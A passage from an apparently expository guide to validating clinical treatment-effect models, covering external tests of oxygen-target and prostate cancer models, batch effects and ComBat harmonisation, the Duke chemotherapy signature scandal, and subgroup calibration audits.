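One of the model's inputs is the patient's risk of dying within 28 days, and the model did worse without it. Buell and colleagues derived this risk separately in each trial, from SOFA (a score of organ failure, here without its breathing component) in PILOT and from APACHE II (a broader score of acute illness and previous health) in ICU-ROX. A risk of 30% may therefore describe different patients in the two trials. A hospital that adopts the model must choose one score and one way to convert it into risk.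 A reviewer should also check whether the conversion in ICU-ROX used deaths in ICU-ROX. That would be a form of leakage, though probably a mild one, because a risk averaged over both arms contains little information about the effect of treatment.

**Cut-offs.** The researchers ranked the ICU-ROX patients by their predictions and divided them into thirds. Because the ranking didn't use outcomes, the significance test is fair, but the thirds can't show whether the predictions as a whole are too high or too low, which an external test should check. Suppose every prediction were 10 points too favourable to the lower target. The thirds would contain the same people and the table would look the same, but many patients in the middle and upper thirds would get the wrong advice. A test of the decision would fix the boundary in advance, at zero or at a chosen decision threshold, and compare the trial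 arms on each side of it.

The two trials also differed in timing and follow-up. PILOT ran from 2018 to 2021 and ICU-ROX from 2015 to 2018, so success in ICU-ROX is evidence that the model can work in earlier patients, but it doesn't establish that the model works in later ones. PILOT also counted anyone who left hospital alive before day 28 as a survivor. Such mismatches usually make a model look worse than it is, so succeeding despite them counts in the model's favor.

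The model performed worse when the researchers reversed the test, training it in ICU-ROX and testing it in PILOT. They attribute this to the smaller training set, which is plausible. But PILOT had more test patients and a sharper contrast between treatments, both of which should make a real pattern easier to detect. The difference would also make sense if the original result was partly luck.

### Do other trials support the pattern?

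Patients in the first third were older and more often had a brain injury, while those in the last third more often had sepsis, a fast pulse and a high temperature. Buell and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which patients with sepsis seemed to do better with more oxygen. That analysis used ICU-ROX, the same trial used to test the model, so it isn't independent support. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, suggests instead that lower targets may help in sepsis.

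The evidence on brain injury is also mixed. Cardiac arrest often causes brain injury by depriving the brain of oxygen. In *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest*, the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand reports the results of LOGICAL, a trial of 1,840 cardiac arrest patients. After six months, 38.2% of those on conservative oxygen and 39.7% of those on liberal oxygen had survived with good function. A simple calculation puts the effect of conservative oxygen between about 6 percentage points worse and 3 points better, so a large average benefit is unlikely, at least for this outcome. This doesn't refute the model, which combines diagnosis with blood pressure, heart rate, age and other factors and may favour different oxygen targets for different cardiac arrest patients.

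No one appears to have published a direct test of the frozen model in HOT-ICU, UK-ROX or Mega-ROX, the large oxygen trials best suited to one. HOT-ICU would be hard to use because it set targets for oxygen pressure in arterial blood instead of saturation. Some of its patients also breathed through open masks, so they have no values for the ventilator settings that the model needs.

UK-ROX is a more promising trial for testing the model. *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* reports that 97 British units randomised 16,500 patients to an oxygen saturation target of 88% to 92% or to the clinician's choice. Mortality at 90 days was 35.4% with the lower target and 34.9% without it. That average difference neither supports nor contradicts the model. If the patients were divided into thirds by predicted effect, the standard error of each third's effect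 would be about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 5 in ICU-ROX. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in effect between the outer thirds.

Even that test would have limits. The commentary *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study* notes that average saturation in the two arms differed by only about 2 percentage points, which would shrink any effect. Staff also excluded 6,589 patients, giving "clinical decision" as the reason. If they did this because they thought a particular target was right for those patients, the trial is missing some of the people for whom a model of individual targets would matter most.

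In *Major NZ-led clinical trial to test AI-guided treatment of critically ill patients*, the Health Research Council of New Zealand announced in 2026 that researchers will refine the model using data from the 40,003 patients in Mega-ROX. They will then run REVOLUTION, a new trial of more than 24,000 patients in 50 intensive care units, to compare care guided by the refined model with standard care.

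Refining the model on Mega-ROX should improve it, but the model used in REVOLUTION will then differ from the one that passed in ICU-ROX, and Mega-ROX can't independently test a model trained on all its patients. The researchers could train the model on some of Mega-ROX's 14 countries and test it on the rest, or leave out each country in turn. They could then check the model separately on UK-ROX before REVOLUTION begins.

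Researchers can also use the trial to check the pattern without the model. Its entry in ANZCTR, the Australian and New Zealand clinical trials registry, describes parallel nested trials. The investigators planned these because conservative oxygen may be best for some diagnoses and liberal oxygen for others. They specified each hypothesis in advance, so a clear difference between sepsis and brain injury would be more credible than one found by searching the data.

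### A prostate cancer model tested in a held-out trial

The ArteraAI model for prostate cancer had a cleaner external test in some respects. It combines digitised images of biopsy tissue with clinical data to predict whether a man having radiotherapy will benefit from adding hormone therapy. Hormone therapy suppresses testosterone, which can slow the cancer but also causes hot flushes, fatigue and loss of sexual function. In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt and colleagues (2023) used data from 5,727 men in five randomised trials. They kept one trial, RTOG 9408, out of the training data and tested the finished model on 1,594 men from that trial. These men had been randomised to radiotherapy alone or radiotherapy plus four months of hormone therapy.

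| Men in RTOG 9408 | Number | Hazard ratio for distant metastasis with hormone therapy (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,594 | 0.64 (0.45 to 0.90) |
| Predicted to benefit | 543 | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) |
| Predicted not to benefit | 1,051 | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |

The P-value for the difference between the two groups was 0.01. Unlike the oxygen study, this study set the boundary between the groups before the test, so it evaluated the same yes-or-no advice a doctor would receive.

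The held-out trial, RTOG 9408, was essential because none of the other four trials randomised men between hormone therapy and none. Those trials compared schedules of hormone therapy or ways of giving radiation, so the training data allowed a comparison of hormone therapy with none only across trials, where the patients also differed. Testing on RTOG 9408 removes that confounding from the test, but not from the training.

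The result is weakest for the larger group, who would not get the treatment under the model. The interval for their hazard ratio includes 0.59, a bigger relative reduction than the trial's average, so the result doesn't show that these men gain nothing. Their absolute benefit may still be too small to justify the side effects, but that depends on their risk of metastasis and on what they value.

The test also leaves open how well the model works for present-day patients. The same North American research group ran all five trials, and RTOG 9408 began in the 1990s, when radiation doses were lower than they are now. If modern radiotherapy alone prevents more metastases, there are fewer left for hormone therapy to prevent. A trial run by another group with current doses would be a stronger test.

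In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised ArteraAI Prostate as software for estimating the long-term outcomes of men whose cancer has not spread. The authorisation covers prognosis, so a hospital that wants to use the model to decide who can skip hormone therapy still has to rely on the evidence from the RTOG 9408 trial.

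## Detecting batch effects between cohorts

PILOT and ICU-ROX used different severity scores, which created a batch effect, meaning a difference in the data that comes from where, when or how measurements were taken rather than from the patients. A batch can be a trial, a hospital, a scanner or one day's run on a laboratory machine. A model may learn to recognise the batch instead of the biology. Ordinary cross-validation will not reveal this, because the same batches appear in the training and test folds.

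### How batches leave marks in data

Gene-expression readings vary with the technician, the batch of reagent and the time of day (Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi, 2014, *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*). Brain scans vary with magnetic field strength, room temperature and electromagnetic noise, even between scanners of the same make with identical settings (Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*). Medical records also vary with hospitals' coding habits. One hospital may record delirium in any confused patient, while another records it only after a formal assessment.

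If every batch has the same average benefit and the same proportion of treated patients, batch effects mostly add noise, which makes real effect modification harder to find. They distort predicted treatment effects when the batch is related to the size of the benefit or to who received the treatment.

### A marker that only identifies the trial

Suppose two equally large trials test the same drug, with half the patients in each arm. In trial A, the drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points, and the average reading of a blood marker is 2.0. In trial B, the drug does nothing, and the average reading is 1.0, only because the laboratory uses a different assay. Within each trial, readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the drug's effect doesn't depend on the patient's reading.

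An analyst pools the trials and trains a model on the marker. Of the patients with a reading of 2.0, 88% come from trial A, so their average gain is 8.8 points. Patients with a reading of 1.0 gain an average of 1.2 points. The model learns that a high marker means benefit, and held-out patients from random folds appear to confirm it:

| Held-out patients | Gain, marker above 1.5 | Gain, marker below 1.5 | Difference |
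|---|---|---|---|
| Both trials together | 8.4 points | 1.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Trial A alone | 10 points | 10 points | 0 |
| Trial B alone | 0 points | 0 points | 0 |

The model would be useless in practice because its advice would depend on which laboratory's machine measured the blood sample. A sample that reads 2.0 in trial A's laboratory would read 1.0 in trial B's, and with a decision threshold of 5 points, that difference would change the advice.

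Leave-one-trial-out validation exposes the problem. A model trained only on trial A predicts a gain of 10 points for everyone, and one trained only on trial B predicts no gain. Each model's predictions are off by 10 points in the other trial, and they no longer depend on the marker.

### Separating within-trial from between-trial interactions

In a regression on the pooled data, the estimated interaction between marker and treatment mixes two slopes:

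pooled slope = w × (slope between trials) + (1 − w) × (slope within trials),

where w is the share of the marker's variance that lies between trials. In the example, the slope between trials is 10 points per unit of marker, the slope within trials is zero and w is one half, so the pooled slope is 5. Giving each trial its own baseline risk does not help. The model must also let the average treatment effect differ between trials.

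Statisticians call this error ecological bias or aggregation bias. The simplest remedy, which *Meta‐analysis using individual participant data* describes, is to estimate the interaction separately in each trial and then combine the estimates. Hua, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *One‐stage individual participant data meta‐analysis models*, insist on the same separation when analysts fit one model to all the trials. The usual way, as *Combining treatment effects from mixed populations in meta-analysis* explains, starts by centring the marker on its trial average x̄ⱼ. Adding that average as a separate term gives

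effect = a + γ_W·(x − x̄ⱼ) + γ_B·x̄ⱼ.

Only the within-trial slope, γ_W, is evidence that the marker distinguishes between patients. The between-trial slope, γ_B, reflects anything that differs between trials, including doses, usual care and assays. *Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis* therefore treats this as trial-level confounding, and reports that many analyses of pooled trials still do not separate the two slopes.

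The separation does not always change the estimates. In the simulations in *Estimating individualized treatment effects using an individual participant data meta-analysis*, models with and without centring gave similar results. Judging by the formula for the pooled slope, this is likely when the trials have similar average readings, which makes w small, or when the two slopes are nearly equal.

Even after the analyst centres one marker, a causal forest with 50 inputs can still distinguish the trials by the combination of inputs. For flexible models, the analyst should rank patients by predicted effect within each trial, group them by rank, and compare the treatment arms within each group before averaging across trials.

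### When the two arms come from different batches

Batch effects do more damage when treated and untreated patients come from different batches. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the risk of death is 10% plus 20 percentage points for each unit of a marker. The laboratory measures the marker accurately in untreated patients, but the assay it uses for treated patients reads 1.0 too high. Among patients with a recorded value of 2.0, the untreated have a true value of 2.0 and a 50% risk of death, while the treated have a true value of 1.0 and a 30% risk. A model that compares patients with the same recorded value will wrongly predict that the drug reduces the risk of death by 20 percentage points.

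If the second assay doubles every reading instead, the apparent benefit is 10 points at a reading of 1.0 and 20 points at a reading of 2.0. An assay that stretches the scale in one arm therefore creates spurious effect modification.

Randomisation does not prevent batch effects between treatment arms, because a laboratory can still process the arms separately. The arms' overall death rates remain comparable, but death rates within the groups sorted by the model do not, because the distorted readings put different kinds of patients from each arm into the same group. An analyst can partly repair the data, since randomised arms should have the same distribution of readings before treatment. In observational data, those distributions may differ even without a batch effect. If one hospital treats everyone and another treats nobody, the outcomes may also differ for reasons unrelated to the drug,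 and correcting the readings cannot fix that.

### The checks, step by step

1. **Count patients by batch, arm and outcome.** The count should cover run dates, scanners and reagent lots as well as trials and hospitals. If one scanner has no untreated patients, the data cannot support a comparison between arms on that scanner.
2. **Plot the data by batch.** Useful plots show each important input against run date, and all patients on the first two principal components (the weighted sums of inputs that capture the most variation), coloured by batch. Separate clusters or sudden steps need an explanation.
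3. **Try to predict the batch from the inputs.** *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* did this with scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites, comparing the accuracy after correction with the accuracy before it and with random guessing. Success does not prove a measurement fault, because hospitals also have different patients. In a randomised trial, however, nobody should be able to predict the treatment arm from data collected before treatment.
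4. **Build a rival model from the batch alone.** For treatment effects, this model gives each patient the average effect in that patient's own trial. If the full model does no better on the pooled patients, its inputs may be doing little more than identifying the trial.
5. **Test within each batch, then on whole batches left out of training.** Software that looks for leakage may warn that folds and studies coincide. When the analyst has deliberately held out whole studies, *bioLeak* (2026) notes, this is expected and is not an error.
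6. **Use repeated samples and negative controls.** In the two-trial example, sending the same stored blood to both laboratories would show that trial A's assay reads 1.0 higher. A negative control is something the treatment cannot have changed, such as fractures before enrolment. If a model finds that the drug "prevents" them, it has found a difference between groups of patients or records.

*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) presents a similar audit and lists what each check cannot establish. Even a pattern that still appears within a single study may come from smaller batches that nobody recorded.

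### How much batches inflate accuracy

Soneson and colleagues measured how much batch effects inflate estimated accuracy, using simulations based on gene-expression data from a colon cancer trial. They divided samples into two groups that did not truly differ and added an artificial batch effect to the training data. Classifiers were wrong about 50% of the time on new samples, as expected with no real difference to detect. When both batches contained the same mix of groups, nested cross-validation estimated this error almost correctly. The estimated error fell as batch and group became more closely linked, and it reached zero when each group had its own batch. Nested cross-validation guards against selecting a model that did well by chance, but it could not correct for the link between batch and group because that link was present in every fold.

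Schuler and Schuler recently found the same problem in real data when they trained a neural network to tell mutant mice from normal ones, using 5,814 skull scans pooled from 23 studies. The network classified 87.2% of held-out scans correctly, but a classifier given only the study each scan came from scored 87.4%. The network correctly identified 80% of all normal mice, but only 32% of those from studies that had also supplied mutants. A simpler method based on skull landmarks failed in much the same way, so the problem came from how the data had been pooled.

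A second network predicted which gene was mutated, and 18 of its 20 errors confused genes from the same study and mouse strain, when about two would be expected by chance. Laboratories tend to study related genes together, so a model that has learned to distinguish laboratories will make biologically plausible mistakes. For the same reason, a reviewer should be wary of a clinical model defended mainly on the grounds that its effect modifiers make medical sense.

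Some real signal may remain after matching. Schuler and Schuler matched normal and mutant mice on study, strain, sex and life stage, retrained the network, and obtained an average AUC (the C-statistic for a yes-or-no outcome) of 0.77 to 0.79 within the matched groups. The AUC fell to between 0.63 and 0.65 in studies left out of training. Batch effects may not explain the whole drop, because different mutations change the skull in different ways.

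A blood test for breast cancer shows how batch effects can undermine a classifier built on human data. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* reports a batch effect from the hospital of origin that the researchers could not remove without losing accuracy. They then tested two classifiers on samples from 37 new patients and 36 controls, collected and processed under the same protocol. The AUCs were 0.55 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

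All three studies concern classification, but treatment-effect models are probably at least as vulnerable to batch effects, because differences in benefit are usually much smaller than differences between laboratories.

### How ComBat works, and how it can go wrong

ComBat is the most familiar method of harmonisation, which means adjusting data so that batches become comparable. For each input, it estimates how far a batch shifts the readings and how much it stretches them. It pulls these estimates towards the average for all inputs in the batch, which steadies them when the batch is small. It then calculates

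corrected reading = expected reading + (reading − expected reading − shift) / stretch,

where the expected reading comes from a regression on any characteristics the analyst wants to preserve.

In the two-trial example, ComBat would move both averages to 1.5. The marker would no longer identify the trial, and the false interaction would disappear. But ComBat would do the same if trial A's patients truly had more of the substance in their blood. Suppose they did, and each extra unit added 10 points of benefit. The average patient would gain 10 points in trial A and nothing in trial B, but after correction both would have a reading of 1.5 and a predicted gain of 5. We cannot tell from the readings alone which correction is right, which is why repeated samples are valuable.

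Analysts try to preserve real differences between groups by including each patient's group in the ComBat model, but this can also preserve false ones. When Soneson and colleagues did this with groups partly confounded with batches, ComBat kept the part of the batch effect that was associated with group, and cross-validation still overestimated the classifiers' performance. When there was little confounding and some genes truly differed between groups, the correction did improve the classifiers.

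When each group had its own batch, ComBat could not preserve the difference between groups, and the classifiers often scored worse than guessing in cross-validation. ComBat had made the two groups' averages equal across the whole data set. If one group then averages 0.1 higher in the 80% of patients used for training, it must average 0.4 lower in the other 20%, so the classifier learns a difference that is reversed in the patients used to test it.

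The leakage rule for imputation also applies to ComBat. The analyst should estimate the shifts and stretches from the training folds only, as *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* recommends, and correct the test patients without using their outcomes. Nieto and colleagues showed why by predicting healthy people's ages from brain scans. The sites covered different age ranges in one experiment and the same ages in another.

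| Correction | Average error, different age ranges | Average error, same age range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 years | 6.3 years |
| ComBat fitted to everyone before the split | 3.8 years | 6.0 years |
| ComBat fitted to training data, but given the test patients' ages | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| ComBat fitted to training data, without ages | 15.9 years | 6.0 years |

The versions with leakage seemed to perform much better only when age and site were correlated. The version that omitted age from the correction avoided leakage, but it removed the age signal and predicted roughly the average age for everyone. In a similar test of predicting sex from scans, omitting sex from the correction lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.70.

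Nieto and colleagues propose correcting each test patient's data once for each possible answer, then training a further model to combine the resulting predictions. On simulated data that contained only site differences, an uncorrected model was 75% to 83% accurate. Their method reduced this to between 52% and 59%, near the 50% expected from guessing. It also cut the error in predicted age to 4.1 years when the sites had different age ranges, but this result may not carry over to a new site, because a person's site revealed the age range. *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead imputes the missing outcomes of test patients. Both methods predict something researchers can observe, so neither transfers directly to treatment effects.

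Harmonisation also has to work in the clinic. Estimating a new hospital's shift requires readings from a group of its own patients. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* warns that when software normalises samples together, one patient's prediction can change with the other samples in the group. A reviewer should ask how the model would make a prediction for a single patient from a new laboratory.

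### Pooled immunotherapy cohorts

Garg (2026), in *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts*, tested whether pooling cohorts helps to predict who responds to immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. The study used data on gut bacteria from 283 patients in four cohorts. In an early analysis, Garg applied batch correction to all the data before cross-validation and obtained an AUC of 0.995, but recognised this as leakage and discarded it. When every step was confined to the training folds, three kinds of classifier performed no better than chance, and none of six correction strategies recovered a signal.

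Garg also measured how much of the variation in gut bacteria went with cohort and with response. Any grouping of patients explains some variation by luck, on average

(g − 1) / (n − 1)

for g groups and n patients. Two groups of responders and non-responders would explain 2.6% of the variation among 39 patients even if response were unrelated to gut bacteria. After subtracting this amount, cohort explained 6.0 to 9.5 percentage points of the variation as Garg added cohorts, while response explained essentially none.

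The cohort effect was not purely technical, because one cohort had gastrointestinal cancers and the others had melanoma. All the patients received the drugs, so the study concerns response rather than benefit over another treatment. Still, anyone looking for effect modifiers in these pooled data would find large differences between cohorts and no detectable signal of response.

### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

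In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University published gene-expression signatures meant to predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They compared cancer cell lines that were sensitive or resistant to each drug, built a model from the genes whose expression differed most, and applied it to tumours. Three Duke trials used such signatures to choose patients' treatment and had enrolled 127 people by July 2010, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012).

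The batch problem arose in a study that claimed to validate the signatures in a randomised breast cancer trial of two drug combinations. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, plotted the gene-expression data by run date and found three blocks. The first two contained all the patients on one combination, and the third, run on a different scanner, contained all the patients on the other. Any comparison of scores between the treatments was therefore also a comparison between scanners. The study did not mention this, but suggested that the signatures might have raised the response rate from 44% to 70%.

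Baggerly and Coombes also found data errors unrelated to batches. The training data for doxorubicin had the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" reversed, which could lead doctors to give the drug to patients it would not help. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and some appeared as both sensitive and resistant. Several gene lists were off by one row. The breast cancer study reported an AUC of 0.943 for its best-performing drug score, but Baggerly and Coombes obtained 0.348 when they tried to reconstruct the score.

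The US Office of Research Integrity's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) concluded that Potti had altered data to make predictors look more accurate. The changes included reversing the responder status of 24 of 133 subjects in one data set and switching the recurrence status of 46 of 89 samples in another. Journals retracted nine papers. Potti settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

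These problems require different checks. Plotting the data by run date reveals the scanner problem, and rerunning the analysis from raw data reveals shifted rows and duplicates. Finding altered outcomes requires comparing the analysis file with the original records. William Barry told the Institute of Medicine's committee that when he did this for the cisplatin signature, the drug-sensitivity values differed from the source, and the signature no longer appeared to work once he used the correct values.

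Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, but resumed them early in 2010 after two outside statisticians judged the approach viable. Duke's leaders had not given the statisticians a new report from Baggerly about mislabelled validation samples, because they feared it would bias the review. The university ended two of the trials in November 2010 and the third in February 2011.

The US National Cancer Institute had been more cautious with another test from the same group, a score for lung cancer. It refused to let the test direct treatment in a trial it was reviewing because it was concerned that laboratory batch effects might influence the score. The Institute of Medicine advises developers to obtain test samples independently of the training samples, preferably from another institution and at a different time, and to prepare and analyse the two sets separately.

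## Checking accuracy in sub-populations

Testing a model on whole hospitals or trials left out of its training shows whether it works in a new place, but may not show whether it works for women, older patients, an ethnic minority or people with several illnesses. These patients are often a minority in every hospital, so the average result mostly reflects how well the model works for other patients. A reviewer has to check each group separately, and will often find that the trial enrolled too few patients from that group to tell whether the model works for them.

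### How a calibrated model can be wrong for a group

Suppose a model predicts that a drug will give each of 1,000 patients a gain of 6 points. The 800 men gain 7 points on average and the 200 women gain 2. The average gain across all patients is 6 points, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But if the drug is worth taking only for a gain of at least 5 points, following the model's predictions means giving it to 200 women whose average gain is too small to justify it.

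Whenever a model is right on average, the errors in its groups cancel:

error in the minority = −(share of the others / share of the minority) × error among the others.

In the example, an error of 1 point among the men cancels out an error of 4 points among the women in the overall average. If women made up only a tenth of the patients, the same error among the men would cancel out an error of 9 points among the women. Good overall calibration is therefore least informative about the smallest groups.

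*Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2023) points out that following a perfectly calibrated model is at least as good as applying the best single rule to everyone. That guarantee covers the population as a whole but not every group within it. The women in the example would do better under a rule chosen for women than they would by following the model.

A model may be inaccurate in a sub-population because it lacks the characteristic that matters, or because its training data included so few members of the group that it shrank a real difference to almost nothing. Illness can also change what a treatment can achieve. Selby and colleagues describe three trials in which 27% to 61% of patients had the outcome and those at the highest predicted risk did not benefit. They suggest that these patients had irreversible disease or other conditions that would have caused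 the outcome regardless of treatment.

### Why accurate outcome predictions are not enough

As with Model B earlier, errors in the predictions for the two arms can cancel in a group's overall death rate but add up in its predicted treatment effect. If a model predicts that 20% of women will die without a drug and 14% with it, when the true figure is 17% either way, the ratio of observed to expected deaths in a trial with equal arms is 1, even though the model predicts a benefit of 6 percentage points and the drug has no effect on deaths.

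Many audits by group report only the accuracy of predicted risk. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* gives a ratio of 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients, which supports the model's risk predictions in those groups but does not test any prediction of treatment effect. *Development and Validation of a Diabetes Risk Prediction Model* estimates how much preventive programmes would help each person, but it compares only predicted risk by race and sex.

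The GRACE score estimates the risk of death in patients with non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome, which includes a common type of heart attack. Doctors use it to decide who needs early invasive treatment, which is a prompt X-ray of the heart's arteries and, if necessary, a procedure to restore blood flow. The medical magazine Pulse reported that in data from 420,781 patients, the score underestimated women's risk of death, which made them less likely to receive this treatment.

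A better score corrects the estimate of risk, but it doesn't show whether early treatment helps women as much as men. *Age and sex differences in the efficacy of early invasive strategy* compared early invasive with conservative treatment in patients with lower GRACE scores. Early treatment was associated with about half the risk of death in men (risk ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.88) but not in women (1.15, 0.48 to 2.72). These results don't rule out a benefit in women, because the women's interval includes the men's estimate and a direct comparison of the two ratios gives a P-value of about 0.12.

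*Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome* (Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues, 2025) added a treatment-effect model to the score. It built the model from 1,111 patients in a Danish trial of early against delayed invasive treatment and tested it on 1,036 patients from the trial's other hospitals. Early treatment reduced events in patients with high predicted benefit (hazard ratio 0.60, 0.41 to 0.88) but not in the rest (1.06, 0.80 to 1.40). Patient characteristics were not equally useful for predicting risk and for predicting the treatment effect. A separate check in women would be imprecise. About 29% of the trial's patients had an event, so if a third of the test patients were women, the interval for their average effect would extend nearly 10 percentage points either way.

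### The check, step by step

1. **Name the groups before looking at the results.** Good candidates are groups that were rare in the training data, groups with a plausible biological difference and groups that have had worse care. The plan should also state which way the model is likely to err.
2. **Compare the average predicted effect with the observed effect in each group,** with a 95% interval. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) sets out the principle: a group's average effect should be the same whether we estimate it from the data or average the model's predictions.
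3. **Test whether the error differs between groups.** Let e₉ be the observed effect minus the predicted effect in group g, and ē the average error weighted by precision. For G groups that don't overlap, calculate

   Q = Σ (e₉ − ē)² / SE₉²,

   and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom.
4. **Allow for the number of comparisons.**
5. **Publish every group,** with the patients and events in each arm, including the groups whose results are inconclusive.

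To check accuracy across ages without splitting patients into age groups, Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest adapting their cumulative check by ordering patients by age instead of by predicted effect. If the running error rises or falls steadily over a range of ages, the model is wrong for patients in that range.

Ranking scores are less suitable for comparing groups, because even a correct model scores lower in groups where true effects vary less. Comparing an outcome model's performance across groups requires similar caution. In some of the settings in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), the performance gap between a group and the whole population disappeared after adjustment for patients' other characteristics.

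Testing many groups produces false alarms, just as testing many effect modifiers does. For ten groups, the strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, would require P-values below 0.005. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It sorts the P-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on, and flags every result up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest are 0.004, 0.009 and 0.03 and none of the others passes, it flags two groups where Bonferroni flags one. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models by group, uses the Benjamini-Hochberg method.

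In a safety check, any correction for multiple comparisons makes a real error harder to detect. Reviewers should also read the uncorrected confidence intervals and treat a wide one as a warning, whatever the P-value.

### How little a small group can show

Take the familiar trial of 1,000 patients with a 30% risk of death, and suppose that 100 of them are over 80, with 50 in each arm. The standard error of the effect in this group is

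√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.092,

so the 95% interval extends 18 points either way. Suppose the model predicts an average gain of 6 points for these patients, and 15 of the 50 die in each arm. The observed gain is zero and the P-value for the error is about 0.5. A paper might report "no evidence of miscalibration in older patients", but the data are compatible with a drug that saves 18 in every 100 of them and with one that kills 18.

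Comparing the model's error in the group with its error in everyone else is even harder. With the standard error of 9.7 points given earlier for a group of this size, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two errors only if the difference is at least about 27 points. Since 30% of the patients die, that is nearly as large as the effect of a drug that prevented every death.

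To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, the group would need about 1,300 patients, so the trial would need 13,000 if the group remained a tenth of the total. Groups defined by a combination of characteristics are usually smaller, so their intervals are wider. If one patient in a hundred is a woman over 80 with kidney disease, the original trial of 1,000 has five such patients in each arm and an interval of about 57 points either way.

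Published checks can be nearly as imprecise. *Personalizing Maintenance Rituximab in Follicular Lymphoma* reports a clear upward trend across four groups sorted by predicted effect, but each group has only 20 patients. With ten patients in each arm and a 30% risk, the interval around a group's estimated effect would extend 40 percentage points either way.

Xu and Yadlowsky's tolerable-error approach is especially useful for sub-populations. If the interval for a group's error extends above, say, 5 points, the model's accuracy in that group is unknown.

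### A diabetes model audited by ethnicity

Few researchers have audited treatment-effect models by group. *Validation of an algorithm for selection of SGLT2 and DPP4 inhibitor therapies* (Güdemann, Young and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative recent example. It tests a model that predicts which of these two classes of diabetes drug will lower a patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, more after six months. The model uses five routine measurements, including age, body mass index and kidney function. Its developers used data from a mostly White population, with too few other patients to check the model's accuracy by ethnicity.

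The audit covered 145,556 courses of treatment in UK primary care records. The researchers first compared predicted with observed HbA1c for each drug class in each ethnic group. DPP4 inhibitors worked better than the model predicted, especially in people who were not White. SGLT2 inhibitors worked as predicted in people who were not White and slightly better than predicted in White people. Subtracting one drug class's prediction error from the other's gives the error in the predicted treatment effect. Positive figures in the table mean an advantage for SGLT2 inhibitors, except in the last column.

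| Ethnic group | Courses of treatment | Original model's overestimate (mmol/mol) | Average advantage after correction | Observed advantage of DPP4 inhibitors where the corrected model predicted more than 3 (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 114,287 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 (3.4 to 6.0) |
| South Asian | 20,969 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 5.0 (3.2 to 6.8) |
| Black | 6,663 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.2 (0.4 to 8.0) |
| Mixed or other | 3,637 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.9 (1.3 to 10.4) |

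The original model overestimated the advantage of SGLT2 inhibitors by only about 1.1 mmol/mol on average across all patients, because most of them were White. The error in Black patients was nearly three times as large, and it could change the choice of drug. If the original model predicted a 2 mmol/mol advantage for an SGLT2 inhibitor in a Black patient, the corrected model would favour a DPP4 inhibitor by 1 mmol/mol.

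Checking the accuracy of predicted outcomes would hardly have revealed the problem. The typical error in predicted HbA1c was 12.3 mmol/mol for South Asian patients and 12.5 mmol/mol for White patients. Shifting every prediction for one drug by 2.6 mmol/mol would raise an error of 12.3 to only about 12.6.

The corrected model did well, but the test has limits. The researchers appear to have corrected and tested it on the same patients, which almost guarantees that the average predicted and observed effects match. It is more informative to divide patients into tenths by predicted effect and compare predictions with observations in each tenth. These generally agreed in every ethnic group. But each tenth of the Black patients contained only about 420 people, so its interval would extend roughly 3 mmol/mol either way, as large as the error that the audit had corrected. Among Black patients with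 a predicted advantage of at least 5 mmol/mol from SGLT2 inhibitors, the observed advantage was 3.1 mmol/mol, with a published interval of 1.0 to 12.9.

The paper reports an average of 0.6 for Black patients, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.7. A minus sign is probably missing, because the intervals for the other groups are symmetrical around their averages. An interval of −0.5 to 1.7 would leave open whether either class is better for the average Black patient.

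Doctors chose which drug each patient received, so their unrecorded reasons could have distorted the observed effects, perhaps differently in each ethnic group. Adjusting for neighbourhood deprivation made little difference. Güdemann and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2025 and found no earlier study that had developed or validated a model for these two drug classes in different ethnic groups. No one had yet audited the newer, five-class version of the model by ethnicity.

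### Three sources of bias

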